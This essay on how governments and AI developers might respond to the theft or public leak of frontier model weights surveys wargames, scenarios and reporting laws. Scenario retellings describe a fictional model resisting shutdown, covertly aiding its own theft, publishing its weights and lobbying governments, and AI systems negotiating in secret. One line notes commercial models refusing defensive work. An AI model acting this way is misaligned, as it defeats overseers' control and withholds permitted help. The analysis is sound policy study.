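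Some players mainly feared falling behind China and wanted to speed up American development or hold back China's. Others mainly feared unsafe AI and would have given up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. This split reflected a disagreement about whether the first country to get AGI would keep a lasting advantage. The more a player believed it would, the more seriously they considered steps that could make a crisis with China more dangerous.

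A president who learned that China had copied an American model would have to make the same judgment. An adviser who thinks the first few months are decisive will see the theft as a disaster and want to reverse it by almost any means. One who expects the United States to regain its lead, as it may if China is short of chips, will advise patience. The exercise suggests that advisers would arrive already disagreeing about this, and that facts about the theft alone would not settle the disagreement.

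Players also couldn't tell whether the technical claims they were given were true. China's timetable and the American company's announcement both relied on claims about what AI could do, and the company had an obvious interest in being believed. How fast players thought the government had to act depended partly on what each of them meant by AGI. Those who expected a first-mover advantage were ready to bypass the government's normal procedures. A developer reporting a theft would probably have the opposite interest from the company in the exercise, because it would want the stolen model to sound manageable.

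In RAND's exercises on an AI-designed virus, Shenk and colleagues found that recommendations depended on the choice between restricting AI models and concentrating on the particular states and groups trying to get such a weapon. A public leak would weaken the first option, because restricting a model no longer does much once its weights are on the internet. The government would then have to watch the people who might use the model, which is harder because the leak greatly increases their number.

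### FlowGPT, and a government that backed the wrong model

Three European exercises used scenarios closer to a public leak. RAND Europe, the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, developed them and ran one each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers.

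In one scenario, criminals are using FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The ministers' own government has publicly supported and funded FlowGPT's developer. In the second half of the scenario, a competitor publishes an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards.

At first the ministers can put pressure on FlowGPT's developer, but doing so means damaging a national asset and admitting that the government backed the wrong product. They also have no reliable way to test FlowGPT themselves, so they depend on the developer's account of how dangerous it is. When the open-weight model appears, their leverage over the developer matters much less, because criminals no longer need FlowGPT.

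If FlowGPT's own weights had leaked, the ministers would still have depended on the developer for information about the model, but the developer could not have controlled the leaked copies. The ministers might also have had to decide whether to rescue the company, blame it or take it over.

The officials spent part of each session arguing about whether the attacks were a national crisis or an ordinary problem for the police and security agencies. Cyberattacks are so common that they can increase greatly before anyone agrees that they are no longer routine. The officials concluded that governments should decide beforehand what counts as a national crisis. National agencies also didn't know how vulnerable their own hospitals, power companies and ministries were to AI-assisted attacks, so they couldn't decide whom to help first.

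The officials disagreed about how widely to share what the government knew about the attacks. Telling only a few trusted allies would protect sources, but sharing broadly, even with potential adversaries, would help more victims. They found it more useful to give the public practical instructions for those most at risk than to raise a general alarm or say nothing.

These players work in governments that would probably have to respond to someone else's leak. In the American exercises, much of the discussion was about what to do to or with China. The Europeans spent more of their discussion on their dependence on a single company and on international negotiations that moved too slowly to help during the crisis.

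### A Canadian workshop on the world of 2030

The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, held a full-day workshop in Ottawa on 26 March 2025. About 30 people took part, including security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. They discussed five scenarios, which Cass-Beggs and da Mota set out in *AI National Security Scenarios*. The scenarios describe possible states of the world in 2030 rather than a single crisis.

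The scenarios vary in how capable AI becomes, how well people can control it and how many leading developers there are. In one, AI hardly improves. In another, it is advanced but falls short of AGI, and society has become dependent on it. In the remaining three, someone has built superintelligence. One actor controls it in the first of these, two or more rivals control it in the second, and nobody controls it in the third.

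In the two scenarios with controllable superintelligence, the main fear is global tyranny if one actor has it and a very fast and destructive war if several do. A theft could turn the first scenario into the second, which would make domination by a single country or company less likely and a war between near equals more likely. This may be why people who fear different things about AI also disagree about how bad a theft would be.

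The workshop recommended preparing for all five cases, including AGI or superintelligence within five years, and preventing anyone from building such systems until a legitimate process had judged the risk tolerable. Such discussions can lead officials to take a wider range of futures seriously, but they provide little evidence of how officials would behave in the first days of a crisis.

### Intelligence Rising, in which the other side can answer

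Players react to one another in *Intelligence Rising*, a game that began in 2018. Teams play the United States, China and technology companies such as Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to build AI that would radically transform the world. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours.

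Theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events across all the games. Companies usually sided with their own governments, so the players formed an American and a Chinese bloc. Teams often reached their goal at about the same time. When one side seemed to be losing, it often used military force to stop the other from deploying its system.

Cooperation was hard and usually happened only when a government imposed it on the companies, by taking them over or forming a partnership with them. Players often broke or cheated on agreements to slow down. Companies told governments that they cared about safety but tended to neglect it internally. Government policy mostly lagged events. American elections disrupted long-term plans, and players found it easier to keep Chinese policy consistent.

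After four years of running these exercises, the facilitators were more worried about a direct war over AI than when they started. They were also more willing to accept China reaching advanced AI first, if an agreement protected the independence of other states. They came to see a guarantee of independence for both democratic and non-democratic governments as critical to a good outcome. The guarantee would also matter after the theft of a model, because a government that trusts its rival to leave it alone has less reason to panic about losing its lead.

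The frequency of theft in the game is weak evidence of how often it will happen in reality, because players who order a theft don't risk prison, sanctions or the loss of a carefully placed spy. The findings also come from what three senior facilitators remembered in structured interviews with an outside expert, and the game is partly meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. Still, it is informative that players so often turned to theft and, when they were losing, to force, because they chose those moves themselves.

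### The theft in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario that describes a theft in more detail than any of the exercises. It involves the fictional companies OpenBrain, in the United States, and DeepCent, in China, and a series of increasingly capable models called Agent-1, Agent-2 and so on.

In the scenario AI 2027, Chinese intelligence must first decide when to steal OpenBrain's model weights. In mid-2026, DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain, and China has about 12% of the world's computing power for AI. Chinese intelligence thinks it can steal the weights, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain will notice and improve its security. If it steals Agent-1, it may miss the chance to steal a much better model later, but OpenBrain's security may be too strong to breach by then.

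In the scenario AI 2027, China expects only one chance to steal from OpenBrain, a fictional AI developer, so it waits for a more capable model. By early 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which triples the speed of its research on better training methods. A capable thief who expects only one chance has a reason to do nothing for a long time, so for real developers, the absence of a known theft is weak evidence that nobody could commit one.

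The US government also waits, with a worse result. OpenBrain shows it Agent-2, and officials are most interested in the model's hacking abilities. Someone suggests nationalising the company, but the president's advisers object, and he settles for stricter security requirements in a military contract. China steals the model in February 2027, before the requirements can make a difference.

An AI system that monitors network traffic notices the theft. OpenBrain tells the White House, and a state is obviously responsible. The rest of the scenario depends on this detection, whether it came from luck or good security. If the theft had gone unnoticed, the president would have had nobody to retaliate against and no reason to change how OpenBrain was run. Real victims often learn much less, and more slowly, as Fireworks AI did.

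The White House adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team, mainly to prevent another theft, but leaves the company privately owned. The president then authorises cyberattacks to sabotage DeepCent, but they do no serious immediate damage. By then, China has moved 40% of its AI computing power to one heavily protected site with no outside network connections.

The failed sabotage challenges the idea that superpowers can deter each other by threatening to disable AI projects, since that depends on sabotage being easy. The challenge isn't decisive, because a site that is safe from hackers may be an easier target for missiles, and the president in the story doesn't order a missile strike. Instead, both countries move military forces around Taiwan to show that they are serious, while DeepCent hurries to get Agent-2 running efficiently.

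Russia also tries to steal Agent-2 but fails because it waited too long and put too little effort into spying on the right places. It regularly obtains American research secrets but has no major AI project to use them in.

Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They wrote the story one period at a time without aiming for a particular ending, then discarded the draft and did it again. They say their forecast is much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than afterwards, and the theft happens two months into the less certain period. In an earlier scenario, from 2021, Kokotajlo correctly predicted American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million, though his team says he got many other things wrong. Those correct predictions are some reason to trust his sense of where the technology is going, but a weaker reason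 to trust a guess about what a president would do right after a theft.

At least one detail in the story has proved accurate. OpenBrain reaches RAND's security level 3 in mid-2026, and outside estimates put the leading American companies at roughly that level that year.

### A later version, with a public leak

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) retells the story with two large changes. OpenBrain now has two American competitors only a month behind it, and its most advanced model resists being shut down. Kokotajlo and Lifland helped to shape it, but another writer wrote it. The model gets out more than once, in different ways, so the story can serve as a comparison between types of leak:

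| Loss | Who can run the model afterwards | What Washington knows | American response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-2, early 2027: China steals it openly | China | That the model has gone | Security staff and stricter contracts at all three companies |
| Agent-4, October 2027: China steals it with the model's secret help | China | Nothing about the theft | None |
| Agent-4, November 2027: the model publishes its own weights | Anyone with enough computing power | That the weights are public | Removal from large websites, sanctions, and offers to other states |

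After the first theft, the companies accept the new security rules but keep racing one another, because each has American competitors only weeks behind.

The president makes a decision about safety without knowing about the theft. American officials find that Agent-4 is probably working against its developers, and he orders OpenBrain to shut it down. He knows that this may cost the country its lead, but not that DeepCent already has a copy and has used it to improve its own model. The United States falls behind China for the first time in the story, and its intelligence agencies can see that China has jumped ahead but can't explain how it happened.

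The public leak divides the world's governments. Agent-4 posts its weights on several websites and file-sharing networks, and copies have spread widely by the time the authorities clear the large platforms. It then writes to political leaders in dozens of countries, offering to help them resist the United States. Washington threatens to expel the diplomats of any government that runs the model and to restrict trade with it. Washington offers governments that refuse the model a share of 15% of American AI computing power and access to a more trustworthy system if they let inspectors into their large data centres. Its closest allies also get limited votes on major decisions about AI.

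The allies accept the offer, but more than a dozen other countries, including Russia, Iran, Brazil and India, turn it down and cautiously begin to use Agent-4. They prefer a dubious model on their own machines to a good one that Washington can take away. This part of the story would be plausible even without a scheming AI, because governments would face much the same choice if a thief had posted the weights. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 has already given some of them a reason to prefer a copy of their own.

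Criminals and terrorists get the model too. Some governments use Agent-4 to defend against these groups, which makes those governments more dependent on it. In December an Iranian drone attack hits an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China hint at nuclear war. The United States strikes back at Iran but goes no further. By the end of the month the leading AI powers have signed a treaty that switches off about 90% of the world's AI computing power for several months. The AI systems have secretly negotiated much of the deal among themselves.

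In his comments on the scenario, Kokotajlo calls this sequence a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic, but he takes it seriously because similar things happen quite often in the exercises he helps run. He thinks the United States might instead have kept racing and won, or there might have been a world war.

The different outcome can't be attributed to the number of competitors alone, because the writer also made the model fight back, made AI somewhat easier to align with human wishes, gave the American government better judgment and made AI more persuasive. The story can't show what any one of these changes would do by itself. The writer thinks close competition has mixed effects. It puts companies under more pressure to neglect safety, but it also pushes them to release powerful models earlier, so the public and the government take notice sooner.

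### Where they agree, and why the agreement is weaker than it looks

In both the exercises and the written scenarios, governments struggle to find out what has happened. The American players couldn't tell who had attacked them or whether a company really had AGI, the Europeans had to trust FlowGPT's developer, and in the later scenario the US government misses a theft completely. Players also repeatedly focus on China, as an enemy, a necessary partner or both. Theft of weights or research secrets is common in *Intelligence Rising* and central to both written scenarios, where the race continues after the first theft.

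The exercises and scenarios differ most over how fast governments can act. European officials found international negotiation too slow for a crisis, and in *Intelligence Rising* government policy usually lagged behind. In the later scenario, the US government organises a worldwide programme of sanctions and shared computing within weeks, and a treaty follows in less than two months. The exercises give more reason to expect delay, but they may overstate it. Officials in a two-hour session have no staff working through the night, and real governments have sometimes moved quickly, as the US government did over Fable 5.

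Losing teams in *Intelligence Rising* also attacked often, while the United States in *AI 2027* stops at sabotage and military signals, although it has just lost its most valuable model. Players may find it easier to start a war than a president would, because nobody dies in a game. Or the writers may have avoided war so that the story could continue.

These sources also overlap. Kokotajlo and colleagues based their scenario partly on exercises, and Kokotajlo uses exercises to judge whether the later scenario is believable. Cass-Beggs and da Mota cite *AI 2027* as an example of scenario work and take up the proposal for deterrence by sabotage. Many of these people know one another's arguments about AI races, so when their stories are similar, it is partly because they started from similar ideas.

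Most of the players in RAND's published American exercises were American officials and analysts, and no Chinese official took part in the Robot Insurgency runs. China's behaviour in these exercises comes from a briefing. On 21 July 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, instead used an AI agent to play Beijing in *Red Kraken*, an exercise about a crisis over Taiwan. Members of two committees of the House of Representatives defended American transport against the agent. Its makers had trained it on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. It changed its plan after each American move and targeted whatever the players had left exposed, first the ports and later the software that schedules cargo.

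An opponent that adapts is a better test than a fixed script. But an agent trained on past operations can at best imitate how China has behaved so far, and there is no known case of a Chinese government having to decide what to do with a stolen American frontier model.

The exercise also lasts only two hours, so players can state a preference but don't have to live with the economic damage from a shutdown, keep allies together for a month or discover that their first guess about the culprit was wrong. After a secret theft, the hardest decisions might come slowly, as small signs accumulate that a rival has improved suspiciously fast. A short exercise that begins with a dramatic briefing is badly suited to testing those decisions.

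The exercises also leave gaps. In August 2026 CNAS was still recommending one on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China's progress towards AGI, a decision a president could face if a theft were discovered. None of the exercises described here begins with a powerful model's weights on a public website. In the European exercise, a competitor chose to publish the open-weight model, so officials didn't have to decide whether a hospital should be allowed to defend itself with a stolen model, or whether to ask the developer for a clean copy.

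## The first decisions after a leak and the outcomes they lead to

A real leak would probably begin less clearly than one in an exercise, with an odd entry in a network log or a message from a stranger claiming to have the file. The developer would make the first decisions within hours, knowing very little, and governments would get involved later. Some options remain available for months, but others are lost after the first day.

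### Finding out what got out

Security staff who notice an intruder can cut off access at once or watch for a while to learn more. Cutting off access limits the loss but warns the intruder, who may erase traces or hurry to use what they already have. Watching makes sense only if the intruder can't reach anything more valuable in the meantime, which will rarely be true on a network that holds a frontier model.

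Staff have to save the logs first. Many systems overwrite old records automatically, and restarting a machine wipes its memory, so evidence can disappear while people are still discussing what happened. Investigators then need to find out whether the complete weights left the company, which version of the model leaked, and whether the code for running it leaked too.

An early-stage proposal sets out a schedule for the first 72 hours after a serious AI incident. In the first six hours, staff preserve the evidence without settling on an explanation. By the end of the first day, an independent evaluator examines the evidence, so that the company doesn't certify its own account. On the second day, experts describe the likely consequences and officials decide what to do about them. The public hears something by the third day. Throughout, written reports separate observations from inferences and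 record disagreements among the investigators.

The plan would suit a developer that wants an outsider to check its work, but many developers would rather reassure people first. Anthropic, for example, filed the papers for its share sale in October 2026, according to thezvi. A company in that position would much prefer to announce that it had found "no evidence" of a theft. Investigators can truthfully write that whether they checked complete logs or the logs were missing. Fireworks AI used the same phrase about its customers' models and corrected itself a month later. An official who hears the phrase should ask which records the investigators had.

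It may also be unclear who in the company has the final say. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Most policies didn't make clear who takes the final decision on serious steps or who can veto it. The scores measure only what companies have published, so a company may be better organised than its documents suggest.

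Companies seem better prepared for a model that misbehaves on their own servers than for a leak. In replies collected in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it could quickly return to an earlier version of a model worldwide. The Chinese developer Z.ai reported that it could do so within 12 hours, had rehearsed an emergency in the past year and had a named incident commander. Nobody has independently checked these claims. An incident commander and a rehearsal would also help after a theft, but returning to an earlier version would not affect the stolen copy.

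### Telling the government and rivals

A developer can call the government as soon as it suspects a theft, wait until it is sure, or say nothing. An early call gives intelligence agencies a chance to look for the copy abroad while the evidence is recent. But the developer can't undo the report if it turns out to be wrong, and it may fear an order like the one that took Claude Fable 5 offline within three days of release. Governments could reduce that fear by promising in advance to treat companies that report quickly more leniently than those that wait.

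In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic had voluntarily promised to notify the US government when a model needed stronger protection than the company's second safety level. Google DeepMind aimed to share information about a model that posed a serious, unmitigated risk to public safety. Both commitments depend on what a model can do, and neither specifically covers theft. The institute found no comparable commitment from OpenAI, Meta or xAI.

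Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have also agreed to share information with one another about threats, including unauthorised access to frontier models. How they use the agreement is unclear. A developer could help protect its rivals, with little commercial harm to itself, by telling them how an intruder got in but not what the intruder took. It would have to do this within days, before the same intruder had finished attacking them.

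### What the law requires

*California SB 53* (2025, AGORA's copy) requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Theft of a model's weights, or unauthorised access to them, counts as such an incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury".

New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition. The amended text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after they determine that one has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe so.

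Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. On a plain reading, the 24-hour deadline doesn't apply to a theft that hasn't hurt anybody yet, because such a theft isn't a critical safety incident, however dangerous the model is.

A theft without injuries could still lead to a reportable incident if the model then contributed to more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in share prices doesn't count as damage, and damage from a cyberattack counts only if the model carries out the attack without meaningful human oversight. A gang that closely directed a stolen model might therefore cause enormous losses without triggering any duty to report.

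The New York State Senate's earlier text was broader, covering theft, inadvertent release and unauthorised access to weights if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The legal briefing *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed that version in December 2025 but had already negotiated an amendment with lawmakers. The amendment replaced the rule with California's wording but set a much shorter deadline.

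The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers the theft of a model even if nobody has been hurt. Its safety chapter, reproduced on the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act, gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. This includes "exfiltration" of the weights, defined as access to them, or their transfer from secure storage, by an unauthorised person or by the model itself. The five days start when the developer reasonably suspects a breach, even if it hasn't confirmed one. The developer then updates its report at least every four weeks and files a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident.

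The code treats accidental leakage as a threat that developers must guard against, but its reporting rule doesn't mention it. The rule's definition of exfiltration arguably covers a stranger downloading a file that the developer put online by mistake. *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force*, an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, notes that the code leaves open the criteria for reporting serious incidents. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the code is also voluntary. Signing it does, however, help a company show that it complies with the EU's AI Act.

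| Event | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | EU code, signatories only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights, nobody hurt | No duty | No duty | 5 days |
| Unauthorised access to weights, nobody hurt | No duty | No duty | 5 days |
| Weights published by mistake, nobody hurt | No duty | No duty | Unclear |
| Outsiders use a restricted model without touching its weights, nobody hurt | No duty | No duty | 5 days if it is a serious cybersecurity breach |
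| Theft of weights that leads to a death | 15 days, or 24 hours if more lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if more lives are in imminent danger | 5 days for the theft, 10 days for the death |

A Californian company that has signed the code would therefore have to report a harmless theft to the EU within five days, but these state laws would not require it to tell California or New York.

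Both state laws forbid a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from its models, or about how it manages those risks, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A company that denied a theft might break this rule, but one that said nothing probably would not. In New York, a large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, which is very little for a company with billions in revenue.

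Both states keep incident reports out of their public records, so they could broaden the duty to report without making the reports public. New York's new AI office may consider additional reporting requirements, and might be able to use that power to ask about thefts that haven't yet hurt anyone.

### When the developer would rather not call

A government that can't rely on a legal duty to report thefts needs other ways to learn of them. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, make ten proposals for the US government and work through three imagined emergencies. In one, a developer has stopped work on a very capable model because it lacks adequate safeguards, but a foreign state steals the weights, probably with an insider's help, and continues developing the model without safeguards. Wasil and colleagues conclude that the government has few options once weights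 have spread, so most of its preparation should go into prevention.

Several of their proposals could still help after a theft, but some depend far more than others on the developer's goodwill. A hotline staffed by people who understand AI would let a worried employee bypass management. But it works only if someone who knows about the theft is willing to call, and a company that has just tightened its secrecy will have few such people. Regular interviews with researchers have the same weakness, and if they were monthly, the news could be weeks old.

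Auditors who work inside the company, like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants, are better suited to a developer that wants to reassure everyone. They have access to security information and don't have to wait for an invitation. They could still miss a theft that left no trace, and auditors who spend years in one company may come to share its outlook.

Wasil and colleagues also want plans with agreed triggers, and regular drills to test them. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should set off an emergency response. A trigger for theft could be simpler. For example, a company could be required to call the government within 12 hours of any unexplained transfer of more than a tenth of a restricted model's weights, even if it was still investigating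 the cause. This would produce some false alarms, but the decision to report would no longer be up to people who have a reason to protect the company's share price.

Companies sometimes admit security weaknesses, though it is much easier to admit a weakness that every competitor shares than a particular theft. In August 2026, Anthropic admitted that its security couldn't stop the most sophisticated government hackers and said that no other leading developer had reached the required level either, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026).

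### What to tell the public, and whether to chase the copies

A developer gains little by delaying disclosure of a public leak, because criminals can already download and test the model. After a secret theft, waiting a few weeks can help if software companies use the time to fix flaws before the thief learns that anyone has noticed. Otherwise, the delay protects only the developer.

After a leak, different people need different information. A hospital needs to know which updates to install first, and the company that makes its software needs the details of the flaw. Most people only need to know what to do, who is investigating and when they will hear more. Publishing everything at once would help attackers, but a vague statement leads to rumours. If the developer makes a false statement, it may not regain the trust of the people it needs to warn, even after correcting it.

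In the first hours, the developer has to decide whether to try to remove copies of the model. If it published the file by mistake and nobody has downloaded it, deleting the file solves the problem completely, so staff should delete it first and investigate the cause later. If others already have the file, the developer can send takedown notices and give hosting companies a digital fingerprint of the weights to help them find copies. But even a small change to the file changes its fingerprint, and earlier developers failed to recall files that had spread. Cloud companies could still refuse to run the model for customers, which would mainly hinder people without their own chips.

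### Naming a culprit and equipping defenders

Intelligence agencies usually gather the evidence against a suspected thief, and political leaders decide whether to publish it. Leaders can accuse a state publicly, raise the matter in private or wait. An accusation is hard to withdraw, and crisis exercises have shown that the right response can depend on who the suspect is. Waiting rarely does much harm, because defenders can repair software and close the intruder's route without knowing who the intruder was.

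Defenders, by contrast, are worse off with every week they wait. The developer can give selected organisations access through its own servers, send software companies a list of the flaws the model has found, or both. It may need the government's consent, particularly for foreign organisations. It also has to loosen the model's restrictions for these users. Otherwise the model may refuse to help them, as commercial models did when Hugging Face investigated the July attack.

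### Pausing, hurrying, retaliating or talking

A developer whose model has been stolen can pause development until it has removed the intruder, or hurry to release a better one. A short pause for security is easy to justify, given the risk of a second theft. A longer pause for safety is harder to justify because the thief probably won't pause, as in the scenario by Wasil and colleagues.

Existing policies give companies a lot of discretion. Stelling and colleagues found that most use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like a pause, and that several judge a risk partly by what competitors are already doing. A company could therefore cite a theft as a reason to lower its standards, since a competitor would already have the dangerous model. The government could overrule the company. For a loss-of-control emergency, Wasil and colleagues want the government to halt development, secure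 the weights and convene AI and security experts within 48 hours. After a theft, securing the weights would protect only the developer's own copies.

The president or prime minister decides whether to retaliate. Sanctions and sabotage don't reliably destroy a copied file, and both invite a response. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that China threatened "countermeasures" over even possible limits on its AI models. An open attack on a data centre would be far more serious and could not be undone.

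Wasil and colleagues point out that once weights have spread, everyone who holds a copy may have to cooperate to control them. The victim therefore needs the thief to guard the file, not pass it on, and not run it without safeguards. The thief has its own reasons to guard the file, since criminals could use it against the thief. The two sides can discuss this privately even if the thief never admits to anything. They could not fully trust each other's promises about how they would use their growing power, but a promise to keep the file away from criminals is much smaller.

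### A model that finds flaws, and how long they stay open

An invented example shows how these decisions interact. A developer has a model that finds software flaws as well as the best human experts, and plans to keep it in-house for a year. The model can find 1,200 serious flaws in programs that hospitals, banks and power companies use. Defenders repair 50 of these a month without the model and 200 with it. On the first day, somebody else gets a copy and can find the same flaws.

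One way to compare outcomes is to add up how long each flaw stays open. A flaw that stays unrepaired for three months counts as three flaw-months. With F flaws, a repair rate of a per month without the model and b with it, and defenders getting access after d months, the total is

Fd − ad²/2 + (F − ad)²/(2b).

The first two terms cover the time before defenders have the model, and the last covers the time afterwards. Each case below except the first assumes the developer takes two weeks to arrange access after deciding to do so.

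| Case | Defenders get the model after | Flaw-months |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders never get the model | Never | 14,400 |
| Secret theft found after six months, then kept secret for three more | 9.5 months | 10,500 |
| Secret theft found after six months, defenders supplied at once | 6.5 months | 8,700 |
| Public leak denied for six weeks | 2 months | 5,300 |
| Theft or leak admitted immediately | Half a month | 4,000 |
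| The same, but defenders repair only 100 flaws a month | Half a month | 7,500 |
| The same, but defenders repair 400 flaws a month | Half a month | 2,300 |

Six weeks of denial add about a third to the total, while halving the repair rate nearly doubles it. Honest disclosure therefore helps much less if nobody pays people to check and install repairs. The backlog from Project Glasswing suggests that repair capacity is a real constraint.

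The calculation treats all flaws as equally dangerous and leaves out the number of attackers. A flaw-month after a public leak is worse than one after a secret theft, because thousands of people may be looking for the same flaw. The calculation also leaves out what each side does next. The four scenarios below describe this, but they are conjecture based on the incentives and cases discussed earlier.

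### Secret theft, found late and met with retaliation

A foreign state steals the model, uses a few of the software flaws it finds for spying, and saves the rest. After six months, the developer finds traces of the theft in old logs and tells its government. Some advisers want to hit back. They ask for secrecy because a sudden wave of repairs would warn the target, so hospitals and software companies are not told about the threat.

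Three months later the government sabotages the data centre it believes is running the copy. The thief loses a few weeks restoring the model from a backup. It retaliates with some of its saved flaws, most of which are still unpatched, perhaps against ports or power companies. It might also publish the weights anonymously. If it did, it would lose its exclusive use of the model, but its opponent would face thousands of new attackers. Criminals would then attack hospitals in countries uninvolved in the dispute.

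If the government supplies defenders first and changes nothing else, the total falls from 10,500 to 8,700 flaw-months. The thief also has fewer unrepaired flaws to retaliate with. But it may notice the repairs and use its best flaws before they are fixed too. Software companies can make this less likely by including the repairs in ordinary updates without saying how they found the flaws.

If the government keeps defenders waiting but talks to the thief privately instead of attacking, it probably avoids the counterattack and the publication of the weights. But the thief keeps the model and nearly all the flaws it has saved, so peace depends on the thief's restraint. Helping defenders promptly and talking privately would be safer together than either would be alone, but the government would have to explain why a serious theft had gone unpunished.

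### Secret theft, disclosed early

In this scenario, an alarm goes off in the first week and the developer calls the government the next day. The developer tells rival companies how the intruder got in, and one of them finds the same intruder on its own network. Two weeks after the call, selected software companies and the hospitals' suppliers start using the model through the developer's servers.

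The government privately tells the suspected state that it knows about the theft, and asks it to guard the copy. The state denies everything, but it may still tighten its security. After about six weeks, when the most urgent fixes have been released, the developer tells the public what happened and which updates to install. The developer's share price falls and politicians demand a response. The thief still has a valuable model, but each month there are fewer targets to use it on.

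If the government instead makes a public accusation in the first week, the suspected state is less likely to talk, and both governments face pressure to look tough. The accusation also gives the thief a reason to quickly exploit the flaws it knows about. But repairs continue, so most of the extra damage is diplomatic.

Withholding the model from defenders would do more harm, raising the total from 4,000 to 14,400 flaw-months. Defenders would need two years to repair every flaw on their own, and until then anyone whose software still had one would be protected mainly by the thief's restraint. Telling the government early is valuable chiefly because it allows defenders to get help early. Most of that value is lost if officials classify the theft and tell nobody else.

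### Public leak with coordinated repair

This time an unknown person posts the weights online. The developer confirms within a day that the file is genuine, gives defenders permission to use it and asks hosting companies not to host it. Well-funded criminals rent chips and have a version without safeguards running within days. Opportunists look for somebody to host the model, which takes longer if the large platforms refuse.

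Defenders get hosted access after two weeks. Other developers offer their own models for defensive work, partly to win customers. There is no obvious state to punish, and hospitals in America and China face the same attackers, so the two countries can easily agree to use their new incident channel for the first time. Attacks still rise for several months. Organisations that can't update their systems suffer the worst damage, and governments may have to send them technicians or help them disconnect old equipment.

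A quick warning doesn't guarantee that anyone acts on it. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a set of scenarios from a European think tank, describes a hypothetical American company that publishes a model able to find obscure flaws. The company adds safeguards designed to survive retraining and withholds the software that turns the model into a reliable agent. Outsiders soon write their own software, and a research group later removes the safeguards without weakening the model.

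In this fictional scenario, the company urges the world to upgrade its cybersecurity, but few listen. Ransomware then disrupts shops, transport networks and local governments, and the major powers often ignore attacks on their rivals. American officials cause billions of dollars in damage just by shutting down infected servers. The outcome is invented, but a real warning could plausibly fail in this way if it came without money or staff for repairs.

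### Public leak denied for weeks

The same file appears online, but the developer claims it is an old test model. Criminals try it and learn within hours that the claim is false. Hosting companies see no reason to refuse a file the developer disowns. The developer also can't give defenders permission to use a model it says isn't its own, so hospitals' lawyers tell them not to use it.

In one scenario, the developer denies the leak. Outside researchers soon show that the leaked file performs as well as the developer's best model, and the government has to correct the denial it repeated to its allies. The developer admits the leak after six weeks, and customers ask what else it has denied. Defenders get access two weeks later, when attackers have already had the model for two months.

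Denying the leak was the only decision that changed, but it ended the early chance to limit hosting and delayed help for defenders. In the secret theft, by contrast, the developer could have waited six weeks to tell the public and done little harm, because the defenders who could repair the software knew about the theft and were already at work.

### Which decisions matter most

The ranking below is a judgement based on how much each decision changes the outcome in the example and how soon it becomes too late to make it well.

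| Rank | Decision | Effect after a secret theft | Effect after a public leak | When it closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Save the evidence and establish what got out | Very large | Moderate | Hours to days |
| 2 | Give defenders the model and pay for repairs | Very large | Very large | Loses value every week |
| 3 | Tell the government and rivals | Large | Moderate | Days |
| 4 | Tell the public the truth | Moderate | Large | Days after a public leak, weeks after a secret theft |
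| 5 | Retaliate or open talks | Very large | Small without a culprit | Open for months, until somebody attacks |
| 6 | Pause or speed up development | Moderate | Moderate | Weeks to months |
| 7 | Name a culprit | Moderate | Small | Open for months, until somebody makes an accusation |
| 8 | Limit copies and hosting | None | Small, except before the first download | Hours |

Retaliation could do more damage than any other decision on the list. It ranks fifth only because a government can usually postpone it without much harm. Saving the evidence comes first because, after a secret theft, nobody can make the other decisions sensibly without knowing what the thief has.

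The order of priorities depends on what the model can do. If the stolen model's main use were to speed up AI research, repairing software would matter less, and the decisions about pausing and talking would take higher priority. If the model could help someone make a biological weapon, giving defenders wide access could do more harm than good, and keeping the model off hosting services would be worth more effort.

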